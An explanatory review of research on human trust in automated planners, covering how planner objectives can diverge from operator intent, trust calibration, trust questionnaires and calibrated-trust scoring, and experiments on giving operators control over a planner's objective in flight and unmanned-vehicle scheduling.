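# Human trust in an automated planner to carry out the operator's intent, and how interface controls shape that trust

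## What does it mean to trust a planner to carry out an operator's intent?

An automated planner is a program that produces a route, a schedule or another sequence of actions to reach a goal. Delivery firms use planners to route vans, schools use them to make timetables, and hospitals use them to plan medical procedures. The operator sets the planner's task and decides whether to use its plan. The operator's intent is what that person wants to achieve, including preferences that nobody wrote into the program. Trust matters because the operator usually has to accept or reject a plan without being able to check everything behind it.

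Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and especially from research on cockpits, ships and factories. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, which write plans as text with no guarantee that the plans are valid or optimal.

### How a planner arrives at a plan

A traditional planner works on a mathematical model of the task. Liu, Dwyer and colleagues illustrate such a model with delivery vans in *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*. The decision variables are the open choices, which here are which van visits each customer and in what order. Any complete set of choices is a candidate plan. Constraints are conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. Here, a van must reach each customer within a time window and have time to drive between stops. The objective function scores each candidate, in this case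 by the total distance driven, where lower is better. The planner then searches the candidates for the best score. Some search methods guarantee the best plan, while others stop at a very good one.

An operator can often check whether a plan breaks a constraint, since that takes one pass through the plan. Checking that no better plan exists is much harder, because it means ruling out every other plan. A single van can visit ten customers in 3,628,800 different orders, and twenty customers in about 2.4 quintillion.

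Even experts can miss the best plan when they plan by hand. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, a computer tool for rerouting flights around storms. Ten had to draw every route themselves while the computer filled in fuel, altitude and arrival time. In one scenario, four of those ten went south of a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel than going north. Three of the ten had not looked at the map of the winds. In a harder scenario, one pilot drew a detour that used 24% more fuel than a more reasonable route. If pilots with this much experience miss the best plan, they are not well placed to confirm that a computer has found it.

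### Two beliefs inside "I trust the planner"

Someone who trusts a planner may believe that it finds the best plan for the stated objective. They may also believe that the stated objective matches their intent. Either belief can be true while the other is false.

Suppose a planner chooses among three routes by minimising time + w × risk, where the weight w sets how much risk counts relative to time.

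| Route | Time (minutes) | Risk | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 2 | Score at w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 6 | 30 | 42 | 72 |
| B | 34 | 1 | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The weight w is the number of minutes the operator would give up to remove one point of risk. Moving from A to B adds 4 minutes and removes 5 points of risk, or 0.8 minutes per point. Moving from B to C adds 6 minutes and removes one point. So A is best when w is below 0.8, B when w is between 0.8 and 6, and C when w is above 6.

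A planner with w = 0 returns A, which is the optimum for that objective. But an operator who would spend two extra minutes to avoid each point of risk wanted B, and by that operator's standard A is the worst of the three. More computing power would not help, because a better search would only return A more reliably. A planner with the right weight, w = 2, can fail in the opposite way if it stops searching early and returns C, when a longer search would have found B.

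An operator often can't tell from a plan which weight produced it. Someone who sees B and assumes the search is sound learns only that w is between 0.8 and 6. Planners with w = 1 and w = 5 pick the same route from today's three, but they would pick different routes if the choice were between 30 minutes at risk 3 and 36 minutes at risk 1. A run of acceptable plans is therefore weaker evidence about the objective than it looks. One response is to let operators set w themselves, but experiments would have to test whether that raises their trust.

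### Planners limited to the variables their designers chose

Getting the weight right may not be enough. If the operator also needs the route to pass a fuel stop and the model has no variable for fuel, no value of w will express that need. Marquez and Cummings (2008), in *Design and Evaluation of Path Planning Decision Support for Planetary Surface Exploration*, treat human intent as integral to planning and replanning a path, so a planning aid has to support the exchange between person and program. Cummings elsewhere calls automated planners "inherently brittle" because their models cannot account for everything. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, say systems are brittle because designers cannot anticipate every scenario in which people will use them.

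Layton and colleagues built one of their flight scenarios around such a gap. An aircraft had just left Cheyenne for San Antonio, and thunderstorms, some too tall to fly over, were scattered across its path. The planner searched for the shortest route that met set limits on turbulence and precipitation. With the default limits, which allowed no turbulence or precipitation, it returned an eastern route between two severe storms that might well have grown together. The planner treated the weather forecast as certain, so it counted a route that narrowly missed a forecast storm as free of storms.

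The fault was in the model, since the eastern route correctly solved the problem as stated. The pilots wanted to avoid the storms wherever the storms ended up, but the model included only the forecast storms. When a pilot loosened the limits to allow light turbulence and light precipitation, the same planner returned a western route that the authors considered more reasonable. The stricter setting had produced the riskier plan, so operators can't assume that stricter limits will make a route safer.

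The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, who may know, for instance, that summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile. The study tested how well this works under three designs, with ten pilots each. Four pilots chose the eastern route when the computer suggested it automatically, three when they had to set limits and ask for a route, and one when they drew their own routes. *An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, a NASA report on the same work, describes this as one design causing four times as many people to accept a poor plan. That is accurate, but it compares four people with one, in groups of ten. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.30 for that difference, so chance could easily account for it.

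Somewhat more evidence supports the broader claim. In a report on 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots, Smith and colleagues concluded that a computer's suggestion can change how people assess the situation if they see it early in their own thinking. If they are right, the person in the loop is a less independent safeguard than assumed.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation involves "uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a person or a machine. Vulnerability means the person stands to lose something if the agent fails. Reliance is what the person then does, which with a planner means accepting, checking, editing or rejecting the plan.

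Lee and See describe trust as an attitude shaped by operators' beliefs about the automation. Trust influences whether operators intend to rely on the automation, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a planner and still not use it because setting it up would take more time than is available. Operators also tend to prefer manual control when they are confident in themselves and doubt the system, and automatic control when they doubt themselves.

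Accepting a planner's suggestion is not enough to show that an operator trusts it. In the Texas scenario, nine of the ten pilots who received the automatic suggestion worked out routes on more than one side of the weather. Several of them produced the western route but rejected it only because of moderate turbulence forecast in its last third, then fell back on the suggested eastern route. One pilot who drew his own routes, without a suggestion, arrived at the same eastern route by choosing one leg at a time, and said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Layton and colleagues describe "overreliant" and "overtrusting" as rather shallow labels, and this evidence gives their view some support, because the labels identify that someone accepted a bad plan but don't explain how it happened.

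Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for bad reliance, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, note that both errors are frequent.

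Automation bias is a narrower idea, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other information, even when the other information is correct. It can lead an operator to follow a bad suggestion despite evidence against it (an error of commission), as when a driver follows a planned route past a "road closed" sign. It can also lead an operator to miss a problem because the automation did not flag it (an error of omission), as when a dispatcher overlooks a late delivery because the planner raised no warning. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, the documented harms range from false legal accusations to deaths.

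### Why more trust is not the aim

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Over-trust exceeds the automation's capabilities, and under-trust (which Lee and See call distrust) falls short of them. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

Pilots in the flight study needed a way to tell when the planner's suggestion was good. In one scenario, following the planner was the right choice because the northern route had the better winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north, compared with six of the ten who drew their own. In the Texas scenario, seven of those same 20 took the planner's poor eastern route. A redesign that made pilots more willing to accept every suggestion would have helped a little in the first scenario and done harm in the second.

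Marquez and Cummings found a similar tradeoff in a tool for planning routes across a planetary surface. With more automation, people's errors in path cost fell to a few percent and they finished about a minute and a half sooner on average. But they also had lower situation awareness (they knew less about what was happening in the task and what was likely to come next), and they showed automation bias. High trust in that tool would usually be justified, but it would be dangerous when the tool's model left something out.

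Miscalibrated trust can also sustain itself. Lee and See point out that operators tend to monitor highly trusted automation less, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Operators who distrust a system leave it switched off, so they never see the performance that might change their minds.

Besides calibration, Lee and See describe functional specificity, which is how far a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. A planner can naturally be divided into its search and its objective. An operator who trusts the search completely and the objective's weights hardly at all may be perfectly calibrated, yet a questionnaire with a single item about "the planner" would record moderate trust.

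Lee and See divide the grounds for trust a little differently, into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Purpose comes closest to the question of the objective, but it concerns the designers' intent, which may differ from the operator's. A planner that saves fuel as intended can satisfy its designers on all three grounds but still fail an operator whose passengers have connections to make.

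### Control features and visibility features

Designers can help an operator judge or correct a planner with two broad kinds of feature. Control features let the operator change the objective, the constraints or the plan. For example, Liu and colleagues recommend letting operators lock the parts of a plan they like and have the solver rework the rest. Visibility features show the planner's search, reasoning, scores or uncertainty. A simple example is a progress display that shows a waiting operator what the solver is doing.

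Control and visibility features can each bear on both the planner's objective and its search. A display of the current weights is a visibility feature that informs the operator about the objective. Locking half of a plan is a control feature that can make up for a weak search by leaving the solver less to explore. A what-if query provides both control and visibility, because the operator makes a trial change and sees the resulting plan before committing to it. For example, a pilot flying out of Cheyenne changed the limits on turbulence and precipitation from "none" to "light" and asked for a new route. The planner returned a western route, which showed how much its first suggestion had depended on those limits.

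## How is trust in a planner measured?

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it, and reliance by recording what they do. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Most of these questionnaires come from older work on automation, robots or relationships between people. The standard ones weren't designed for planners, so they may not capture either belief that matters here: that the planner searched well, and that its objective matches the operator's intent.

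### Single ratings and Muir's four items

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask a single question, such as how much the operator trusts that the planner found the best solution. This question is about the planner's search, so an operator could answer "completely" while thinking that the planner had minimised the wrong thing.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied language-model assistants that draft a plan for an everyday task, such as booking a flight, and then carry it out. Participants were asked whether they trusted that executing the plan would give a correct outcome "based on the task instructions", and answered yes or no. This question comes closer to measuring trust that the planner will carry out the operator's intent, but it leaves out any part of that intent missing from the instructions.

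Single ratings are quick enough to repeat after every plan, but researchers can't check one answer against others on the same subject. Scharowski and colleagues consider them less suitable for complex ideas such as trust. In *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2018) defend them as reliable. Their participants gave seven separate ratings, each from 1 to 7, to a planner that routed electricians between customers. One question was "Overall, how much do you trust the optimisation solver?" The others covered how properly the planner did its job, how well the participant understood its strategy, whether they could count on it, how consistent it was, how satisfied they were and how much faith they had in it for future problems.

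Several of these ratings resemble human-factors researcher Bonnie Muir's four items, which cover predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust. Faith here means confidence about situations the operator hasn't yet seen. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) used Muir's items after each of ten rounds in which participants supervised a simulated robot.

A trust measure that rewards predictability may penalize a planner for finding a good route nobody had thought of. An operator who could predict every plan would also have little need for the planner. This problem arose in Zahedi and Sreedharan's experiment because participants saw a different map from the robot's, so the route that was optimal on the robot's map looked wrong to them.

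### The Jian, Bisantz and Drury scale

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published what is now the most used trust scale in this field. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are unfavourable, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are favourable, including "I am confident in the system" and "The system is dependable". In the original work, ratings of trust and distrust had a correlation of about −.95, so Jian and colleagues treated them as opposite ends of one dimension. Many later researchers reverse the five unfavourable ratings and average all twelve into one score.

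Scharowski and colleagues tested that practice on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, one working properly and the other failing. Trust and distrust correlated at −.70, and a model with a single underlying attitude fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate trust and distrust fitted better, although its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was .103, above the researchers' limit of .06. Both sets of items were internally consistent, meaning that people who agreed with one item in a set tended to agree with the rest (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, was .94 for trust and .88 for distrust). The researchers recommend reporting the two scores separately.

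Two operators who need quite different help can get nearly the same single score. Suppose one admires a planner's search but suspects that its objective favours the company over the passengers, and so answers 6 to all twelve statements. Reversing the five unfavourable answers turns them into 2s, and the average is 4.3. A newcomer with no opinion who answers 4 throughout gets 4.0.

Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the two-score result. All the distrust items are negatively worded, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements, which can produce two clusters of answers from one attitude. Separate scores for trust and distrust also don't distinguish trust in the planner's search from trust in its objective. For example, one of the twelve statements, as printed in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), combines suspicion of the system's "intent,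 action, or outputs".

The failures in the validation videos were also blatant. The chatbot answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it worked and 2.00 when it failed. A planner typically fails by producing a route somewhat longer than necessary, and these results can't show whether the scale would detect such a small failure.

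Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested a subtler difference. They gave 22 US Army drone operators a target-detection aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate, and measured trust with this scale and another questionnaire. The change in accuracy did not produce the expected difference in trust, although operators' fatigue seemed to affect the result. The scale may not have been sensitive enough, the operators may not have noticed the errors, or the study may have had too few operators. With about eleven people per group, a study can reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly 1.2 standard deviations.

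In Liu and colleagues' routing study, participants who could rearrange the routes trusted a planner whose routes were 15% longer significantly less than the good planner. Among participants who could only look at the routes, the difference in trust was not significant. The rating was evidently sensitive enough once participants had a way to find the difference between the planners. I expect the same of most trust questionnaires, because they can only record what operators have been able to find out.

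### Körber's questionnaire and propensity to trust

Körber's 2018 trust-in-automation questionnaire has six subscales: reliability and competence, understanding and predictability, familiarity, the intentions of the developers, propensity to trust, and trust itself. *TailCue* (2025), a study of a robotic tail for automated vehicles, used the understanding and trust subscales. The understanding items include "I was able to understand why things happened", and the two trust items are "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". He et al. used four of the subscales to measure trust and treated the other two, familiarity and propensity to trust, as characteristics of the participant.

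Separate subscales suit planners better than one total score, since an operator can find a planner competent and still not understand it. But no subscale in Körber's questionnaire covers the operator's intentions. The closest one covers the developers' intentions, and Lee and See's "purpose" also leaves out the operator's.

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) addresses that gap more directly with a newer questionnaire, which measures how far people think an AI system's values match their own. It has thirteen items, or six in its short form. Scores on the short form had a correlation of .73 with overall trust, so the two share about half their variance. The short form also distinguished aligned from misaligned systems in driving and travel-agent scenarios, though one further comparison in the driving scenario was small and not significant (d = 0.20, p = .076). The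 travel-agent result is the more encouraging one for planners, but the scale measures only perceived alignment, and a participant can feel understood by a planner that has the wrong weights.

Propensity-to-trust scales are meant to measure how trusting a person generally is before they use a particular system. An early example by Singh and colleagues, from 1993, includes the statement "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Researchers use the scores to check whether one group in an experiment was more trusting from the start.

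A measure of people's general propensity to trust machines only works if their scores stay stable from one planner to the next. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people a six-item propensity scale after they used each of four planners. Answers to four of the six items differed significantly between planners. The researchers had replaced "machine" with "AI planner" in the items, so people may have rated the planner they had just used rather than machines in general. Giving the scale once, before people see any planner, would avoid much of this problem.

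### Why results from different questions don't transfer

Confidence, satisfaction, perceived performance and trust are different things, although people often give them similar ratings. For example, the earlier operator who got the fastest route but wanted a safer one could rate the planner's performance highly, because the route is the fastest, and feel confident that the search was sound. The same operator could be dissatisfied with the plan and unwilling to trust the planner next time. Averaging the four ratings would give a middling score that hides these differences.

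Ratings of understanding and trust also diverged in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Showing people the planner's progress raised their ratings of how well they understood it, whether the planner was good or poor, but raised overall trust only in the poor one. Confidence and satisfaction diverged in an experiment on scheduling unmanned vehicles. "Confidence" is especially ambiguous, since it can refer to the planner, to one plan or to the operator's own decision about that plan.

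Questionnaires with "trust" in the title can measure different things. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used one in which people estimated what percentage of the time the robot was reliable, and another that included statements about how the robot's movements made them feel. Someone could reasonably answer that a robot is reliable 95% of the time but unnerving to stand beside. Most of the items about movement would be meaningless for a planner that runs on a screen.

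Researchers also alter the standard scales. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of the questionnaires they use, and few then check that the new version still works. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) adapted Körber's questionnaire into ten items, one of which states that explanations make it easier to decide when to trust the system. A person could agree strongly because the explanations had convinced them not to trust the system, and counting that answer toward a trust score would wrongly raise it.

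Scoring can cause problems even when a study keeps the items. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) used a twelve-item trust questionnaire without its familiarity item and reversed items 6 to 11 so that high scores would mean trust. The description fits the Jian scale, but in that scale's original order, items 6 to 11 are already favourable, so reversing them would make high scores mean distrust. The scoring would be correct if the study listed the items in a different order, as it may have, but readers need to know the order before comparing its averages with those of other studies.

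### What people do with the plan

Behaviour avoids the problem of wording. It has a different problem, which is that people do the same thing for different reasons.

| Behaviour | What a study can record | Reasons other than trust or distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | Approving a plan or its next action | No time to look further, or no better option in sight |
| Checking | Watching the plan run, or inspecting its details | Mistakes are costly, or there is nothing else to do |
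| Editing | Adding, deleting or rewriting steps | Personal taste, or fixing the format |
| Overriding | Stopping the plan or entering a different action | Knowing something that the planner was never told |
| Exploring alternatives | Time spent, and whether the operator found a better plan | Curiosity, or a slow interface |

The interface used by He and colleagues allowed a detailed record of how participants intervened. Participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps of the plan. While the assistant carried it out, they could approve each proposed action, give written feedback and get another proposal, or choose an action themselves. But a raw count of edits would not separate doubts about the plan from fixes to its format. The assistant turned each main step into exactly one action, so a participant who split a step may only have been fixing the format.

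Evaluation time is an equally ambiguous measure of trust. Liu and colleagues timed how long participants spent evaluating each set of routes, with a limit of five minutes per problem. Non-experts took significantly longer when they could rearrange the routes than when they could only view them, but experts did not. The extra time might reflect suspicion, or just that they had routes to move around. Recording whether participants found a shorter route, as this study also did, is a better way to judge whether the time was well spent.

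Incentives also matter when measuring trust. Zahedi and Sreedharan's participants could watch the robot or label images for extra pay. They earned 100 points if the robot succeeded, or 200 if they had been labelling images meanwhile. They lost 200 if it failed while they were not watching, and earned 50 if they watched and stopped a faulty plan.

Let p be the participant's estimate of the chance that the robot succeeds, and assume that anyone watching would catch a faulty plan. Then:

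- Labelling images is worth 200p − 200(1 − p) points on average.
- Watching is worth 100p + 50(1 − p) points on average.

Labelling earns more than watching the robot when p, the robot's chance of success, is above about 0.71. If labelling earned 50 points instead of 100, the threshold would be about 0.83. A participant who put the robot's chance of success at 75% should therefore label when the reward is 100 points and watch the robot when it is 50, even though their trust is the same. So a difference in checking between two studies may only reflect a difference in the points offered.

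The researchers also excluded participants who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of its behaviour. This is reasonable for studying how the behaviour affects trust, but it removes the people who relied on the robot most, so the remaining sample can't be used to estimate how common such heavy reliance is.

### Scoring calibrated trust

None of these measures shows by itself whether trust is deserved. For that, a researcher has to compare each judgement with the quality of the plan. He and colleagues count a match when a person trusts a good plan or distrusts a bad one:

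calibrated trust = (good plans trusted + bad plans distrusted) ÷ all plans judged

The same formula scores reliance if "accepted" replaces "trusted" and "rejected" replaces "distrusted". If six of ten plans are good, someone who accepts all ten is right about six and scores 0.6. Someone who accepts five good plans and one bad one, and so rejects the other three bad plans, is right about eight and rightly scores higher, at 0.8.

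| Plans | What the operator accepts | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 good, 4 bad | Everything | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0.6 |
| 6 good, 4 bad | Five good, one bad | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0.8 |
| 6 good, 4 bad | Four good, none bad | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.8 |
| 9 good, 1 bad | Everything | 9 of 9 | 1 of 1 | 0.9 |
| 9 good, 1 bad | Seven good, none bad | 7 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 0.8 |

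When nine of the ten plans are good, an operator who accepts everything scores 0.9 without showing any ability to tell a good plan from a bad one. An operator who catches the one bad plan but wrongly rejects two good ones scores lower. The score has gone up because the planner improved, so it would be a mistake to credit the operator, or a new interface, with better judgement.

Studies should report acceptance rates for good and bad plans separately. An operator who accepts every plan has a rate of 100% for both, however good the planner is. Separate rates also show which mistakes people make. In the table, two operators score 0.8 on the same ten plans, but one accepts a bad plan and the other never does. That difference matters more than the score if a bad plan would send an aircraft into a thunderstorm.

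In the flight study, 95% of the pilots who could get a route from the computer took the good northern one and 35% took the poor eastern one, for a combined score of 0.8. Unlike the combined score, the two percentages show that the pilots discriminated between good and poor routes but were still vulnerable to accepting a poor one.

Chen and colleagues scored people on two plans per planner, giving one point for each correct plan accepted or incorrect plan rejected. Their classical planner was always correct, and their basic language-model planner was correct half the time. Someone who accepted every plan would therefore score 2 for the classical planner and 1 for the language-model planner. The averages were 1.76 and 1.52, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would not have shown that people judged the classical planner's plans more skilfully,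 because there were no incorrect ones to reject.

He and colleagues chose six tasks and the assistant's initial plan was correct in three of them, so accepting every initial plan would score 0.5. But some participants could edit their plans, which could make a bad plan good or a good plan bad. Two groups that judged plans in the same way could then get different scores because they were judging different plans.

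Measuring separate acceptance rates for good and bad plans requires enough plans of each kind. If each person sees ten plans and only one is bad, their acceptance rate for bad plans can only be 0% or 100%. A study of a very good planner may therefore have to include more bad plans than the planner would normally produce, which may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

### Deciding which plans are good

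The formula also needs a cut-off for what counts as a good plan. He et al. graded plans from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as good. A plan graded 4 covered the task's requirements but had missing or incorrect details, such as a parameter for one of the actions. Such a fault would be serious in a credit card payment but perhaps minor in a holiday itinerary.

Suppose ten plans include six graded 5, two graded 4 and two graded lower. Ana accepts the eight best and Ben accepts only the six best. If only a 5 counts as good, Ben scores 1.0 and Ana 0.8. If a 4 also counts as good, the scores swap, even though neither operator has changed their behaviour. Researchers who report one cut-off should therefore at least check whether another would reverse their conclusion.

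The choice is just as open for routes. Liu and colleagues' medium and poor planners returned routes 15% and 30% longer than the good planner's. If each planner supplied a third of the routes, accepting everything would score 0.33 if "good" meant within 10% of the best route, and 0.67 if it meant within 20%. The best route is not always certain either. The good planner's routes were the best that the researchers' software had found in up to 30 minutes, and one participant shortened one by 3.8%.

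A cut-off based on distance also assumes that the operator wants to minimise distance. An operator who rejects the shortest route because it is too risky would count as under-trusting, even though they correctly saw that the objective was wrong. Studies can make the scoring fair by giving participants an explicit goal, but this leaves out preferences that the goal doesn't state. To measure trust in a planner to carry out the operator's intent, a researcher would have to learn what each operator wants before showing them any plan, and grade the plans against those wants.

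### When to ask

A trust rating given before a person uses a planner mostly reflects reputation and general attitude. It can help explain who agrees to try a planner, but it can't be well calibrated to a planner the person has never seen. For this reason, the scale recommended in *Metrics for Explainable AI* assumes considerable experience with the system.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* also criticises existing trust scales for treating trust as a fixed state to be measured once, at the end. It recommends repeating at least some items after individual trials to show how trust changes. A final rating of 4 could come from an operator who never had a strong view, or from one who trusted the planner fully until the last plan went wrong. But answering twelve items after every plan would be tedious, and repeated questions about trust may make people look harder at the plans. Asking one or two items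 during the task and giving a full questionnaire at the end is a reasonable compromise.

Trust ratings also depend on whether people know how the plan turned out. Chen and colleagues asked for trust in the planner after showing each plan, and again after revealing whether it was correct or giving the person some other help. For the classical planner, average trust rose from 5.68 to 6.27 out of 7 once people learned that its plans were right. The earlier rating is the one to compare with a decision to accept the plan, because it reflects what people believed when they still had to take the risk. However, each planner produced two plans, so when people gave the earlier rating for the second plan, they already knew how the first had gone.

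The timing of decisions also needs care. In that study, people accepted or rejected plans from the classical planner and the basic language model before learning whether the plans were correct. With the version that explained itself, they decided after reading an explanation that stated whether the plan was right. Rejecting a faulty plan after reading such an explanation takes much less judgement than spotting the fault unaided.

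## Does control over the planner's objective raise trust?

Letting the operator set the weights in a planner's objective can bring it closer to the operator's intent. Forest and colleagues tried this in 2007 with six people, who planned a mission for several unmanned aircraft against targets of known value and risk. Some versions of the interface had sliders for the weights on five quantities: the total value of the targets, risk, the share of available missiles used, distance and mission time. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, reports that participants gave their highest ratings to the interface that offered the most control over the objective. They found the weights intuitive to adjust and trusted the planner's solution more.

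However, the best plans came from an interface that didn't let people change the objective. "Best" here means higher target value and shorter mission time, which the instructions had encouraged participants to aim for.

### Why trust can rise while scores fall

Both results can be right if operators care about more than the criteria in the instructions. Suppose plan X destroys targets worth 90 points in 60 minutes, while plan Y destroys targets worth 85 points in 65 minutes with half the risk of losing aircraft. X is better on both criteria, but an operator who also wants to avoid losing aircraft prefers Y and can get it by moving the risk slider. That operator has good reason to trust the planner more, since it now produces the plan they wanted, even though Y scores worse.

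Participants' comments fit this explanation. They said afterward that they had settled on their own tolerance for risk and had considered more than time and target value. Some may also have set the sliders badly, and it is impossible to tell from the scores which of the weaker plans were deliberate. Even a deliberate choice of Y is a success only from the operator's point of view, because a commander who meant the instructions literally would prefer the interface without sliders.

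Control can also do little to improve a score of this kind. If a fixed planner finds the plan that scores highest on the researchers' criteria, an operator who changes the weights can only match that score or lower it. Control could raise the score only if the fixed objective differed from those criteria or the search missed a better plan.

The evidence that trust rose is weak. With six people, even a unanimous preference for one interface over another only just passes the usual threshold (a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.03), and a preference by five of the six does not (p = 0.22). The trust ratings come from a master's thesis by Thomer (2007), who reported a significant effect on trust. But Thomer had designed the controls and displays together to help people judge how far to trust the planner, so the effect can't be attributed to the sliders alone. Thomer also concluded that operators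 needed more information about the planner and its solutions before they could calibrate their trust.

These operators were planning before the mission began. Each search took 20 to 30 seconds, and the whole process could take up to 15 minutes. Someone supervising vehicles already in motion may have only seconds to decide, and five sliders might hinder them more than help.

### A planner that works by auction

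In an earlier MIT experiment, people supervised several moving vehicles with a planner whose objective they could not change. About 35% of them found the planner frustrating, and one wrote that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", as Clare recounts. In response, Clare, Cummings and colleagues added control over the objective to the same simulation (*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, 2012).

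Thirty students and researchers took part, and only one had military experience. Each supervised four simulated vehicles: two unarmed aircraft, one armed aircraft and a boat. The vehicles searched an area for ten hidden, moving targets and tracked the ones they found. Participants labelled each target friendly, hostile or unknown, and had to approve every missile launch.

The vehicles divided up the work by a kind of auction. Each vehicle picked the tasks that would add most to its own plan's score, and bid the amount each task would add. Neighbouring vehicles then exchanged bids, and each task went to the highest bidder. A vehicle that lost a task picked again, and these two steps repeated until no two vehicles claimed the same task. The algorithm always ends without such conflicts, although a better division may still exist.

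Operators could create a task for the armed aircraft to circle at a chosen spot, but otherwise they could not assign a task to a particular vehicle. Changing the weights changed the bids, and the vehicles then worked out among themselves who would go where. The objective used five quantities:

- the area covered
- the search and loiter tasks that the operator had created
- the targets tracked
- the hostile targets destroyed
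- fuel efficiency

Each quantity had a weight of 1 when switched on and 0.05 when switched off. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when off so that the planner would not schedule attacks without the operator's permission.

As a simplified example, suppose a vehicle has room for one more task. Tracking a target would raise the tracking quantity by 0.5, and exploring a new area would raise the coverage quantity by 0.3.

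| Switched on | Bid for tracking | Bid for exploring | The vehicle prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | 0.5 | 0.015 | Track |
| Coverage only | 0.025 | 0.3 | Explore |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.3 | Track |

With both switched on, another vehicle closer to the target might outbid this one by bidding 0.7 to track it. This one would then explore instead, so the team would do some tracking and some exploring.

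Ten participants had checkboxes and could switch on any combination of the five quantities. Another ten had radio buttons, which allowed only one at a time. The remaining ten had the original planner with its fixed objective. No participant could make one goal count twice as much as another, because the researchers ruled out intermediate weights on the grounds that people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

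### The schedule comparison screen

When the planner found a schedule at least 5% better than the current one, a button turned green and flashed. Pressing it opened a screen with three coloured shapes: grey for the current schedule, green for the planner's proposal, and blue for a working copy the operator could modify. A grid on each shape showed the area the vehicles were likely to search. Below the grid, a ladder showed what percentage of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule included.

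The operator could make a what-if query by dragging a task that the planner had left out into the middle of the screen. The planner then tried to build a new schedule that included the task, and the blue shape changed to show the consequences. If the vehicles already had little spare capacity, the planner might not be able to fit the task in. The operator then accepted the working schedule or kept the current one.

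All three groups had this what-if query, so even people with the fixed objective had some control over the plan. The experiment can therefore show what control over the objective adds to an interface that already lets operators try out changes, but not how any of the three interfaces would compare with one whose plans people could only accept or reject.

### More confidence without better missions

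Each person completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders throughout were to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, new orders arrived every five minutes. The first were to cover as much area as possible, and the last were to destroy all hostile targets. The orders forbade any attack for the first ten minutes.

Clare and colleagues found no significant difference between the three groups in overall mission performance, measured by area searched, targets found, time spent tracking and hostile targets destroyed. Similarly, in an earlier missile-planning study by Cummings and Bruni, people who could rank the criteria in the planner's objective did no better than people who planned more manually, although they needed fewer steps. *Human-automated planner collaboration in complex resource allocation decision support systems* reports that none of three ways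 of sharing that kind of work with a planner was clearly best.

Control over the objective did help when the orders had a single goal. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the goal was to search for new targets, radio-button users found significantly more of them than either of the other groups. They had to choose one priority, which matched the orders.

However, most of the orders named two or three goals, so radio-button users had to keep switching between buttons to pursue them all. They changed the objective an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for checkbox users. Four of the ten radio-button users complained in writing about being limited to one priority.

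Three of the ten radio-button users also broke the rules of engagement by destroying a hostile target while the orders forbade it. None of the other 20 people broke the rules. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test), though comparing the radio-button users with either other group of ten alone gives p = 0.21. Clare and colleagues think the extra switching made mistakes more likely, but say they cannot rule out poor training or poor design.

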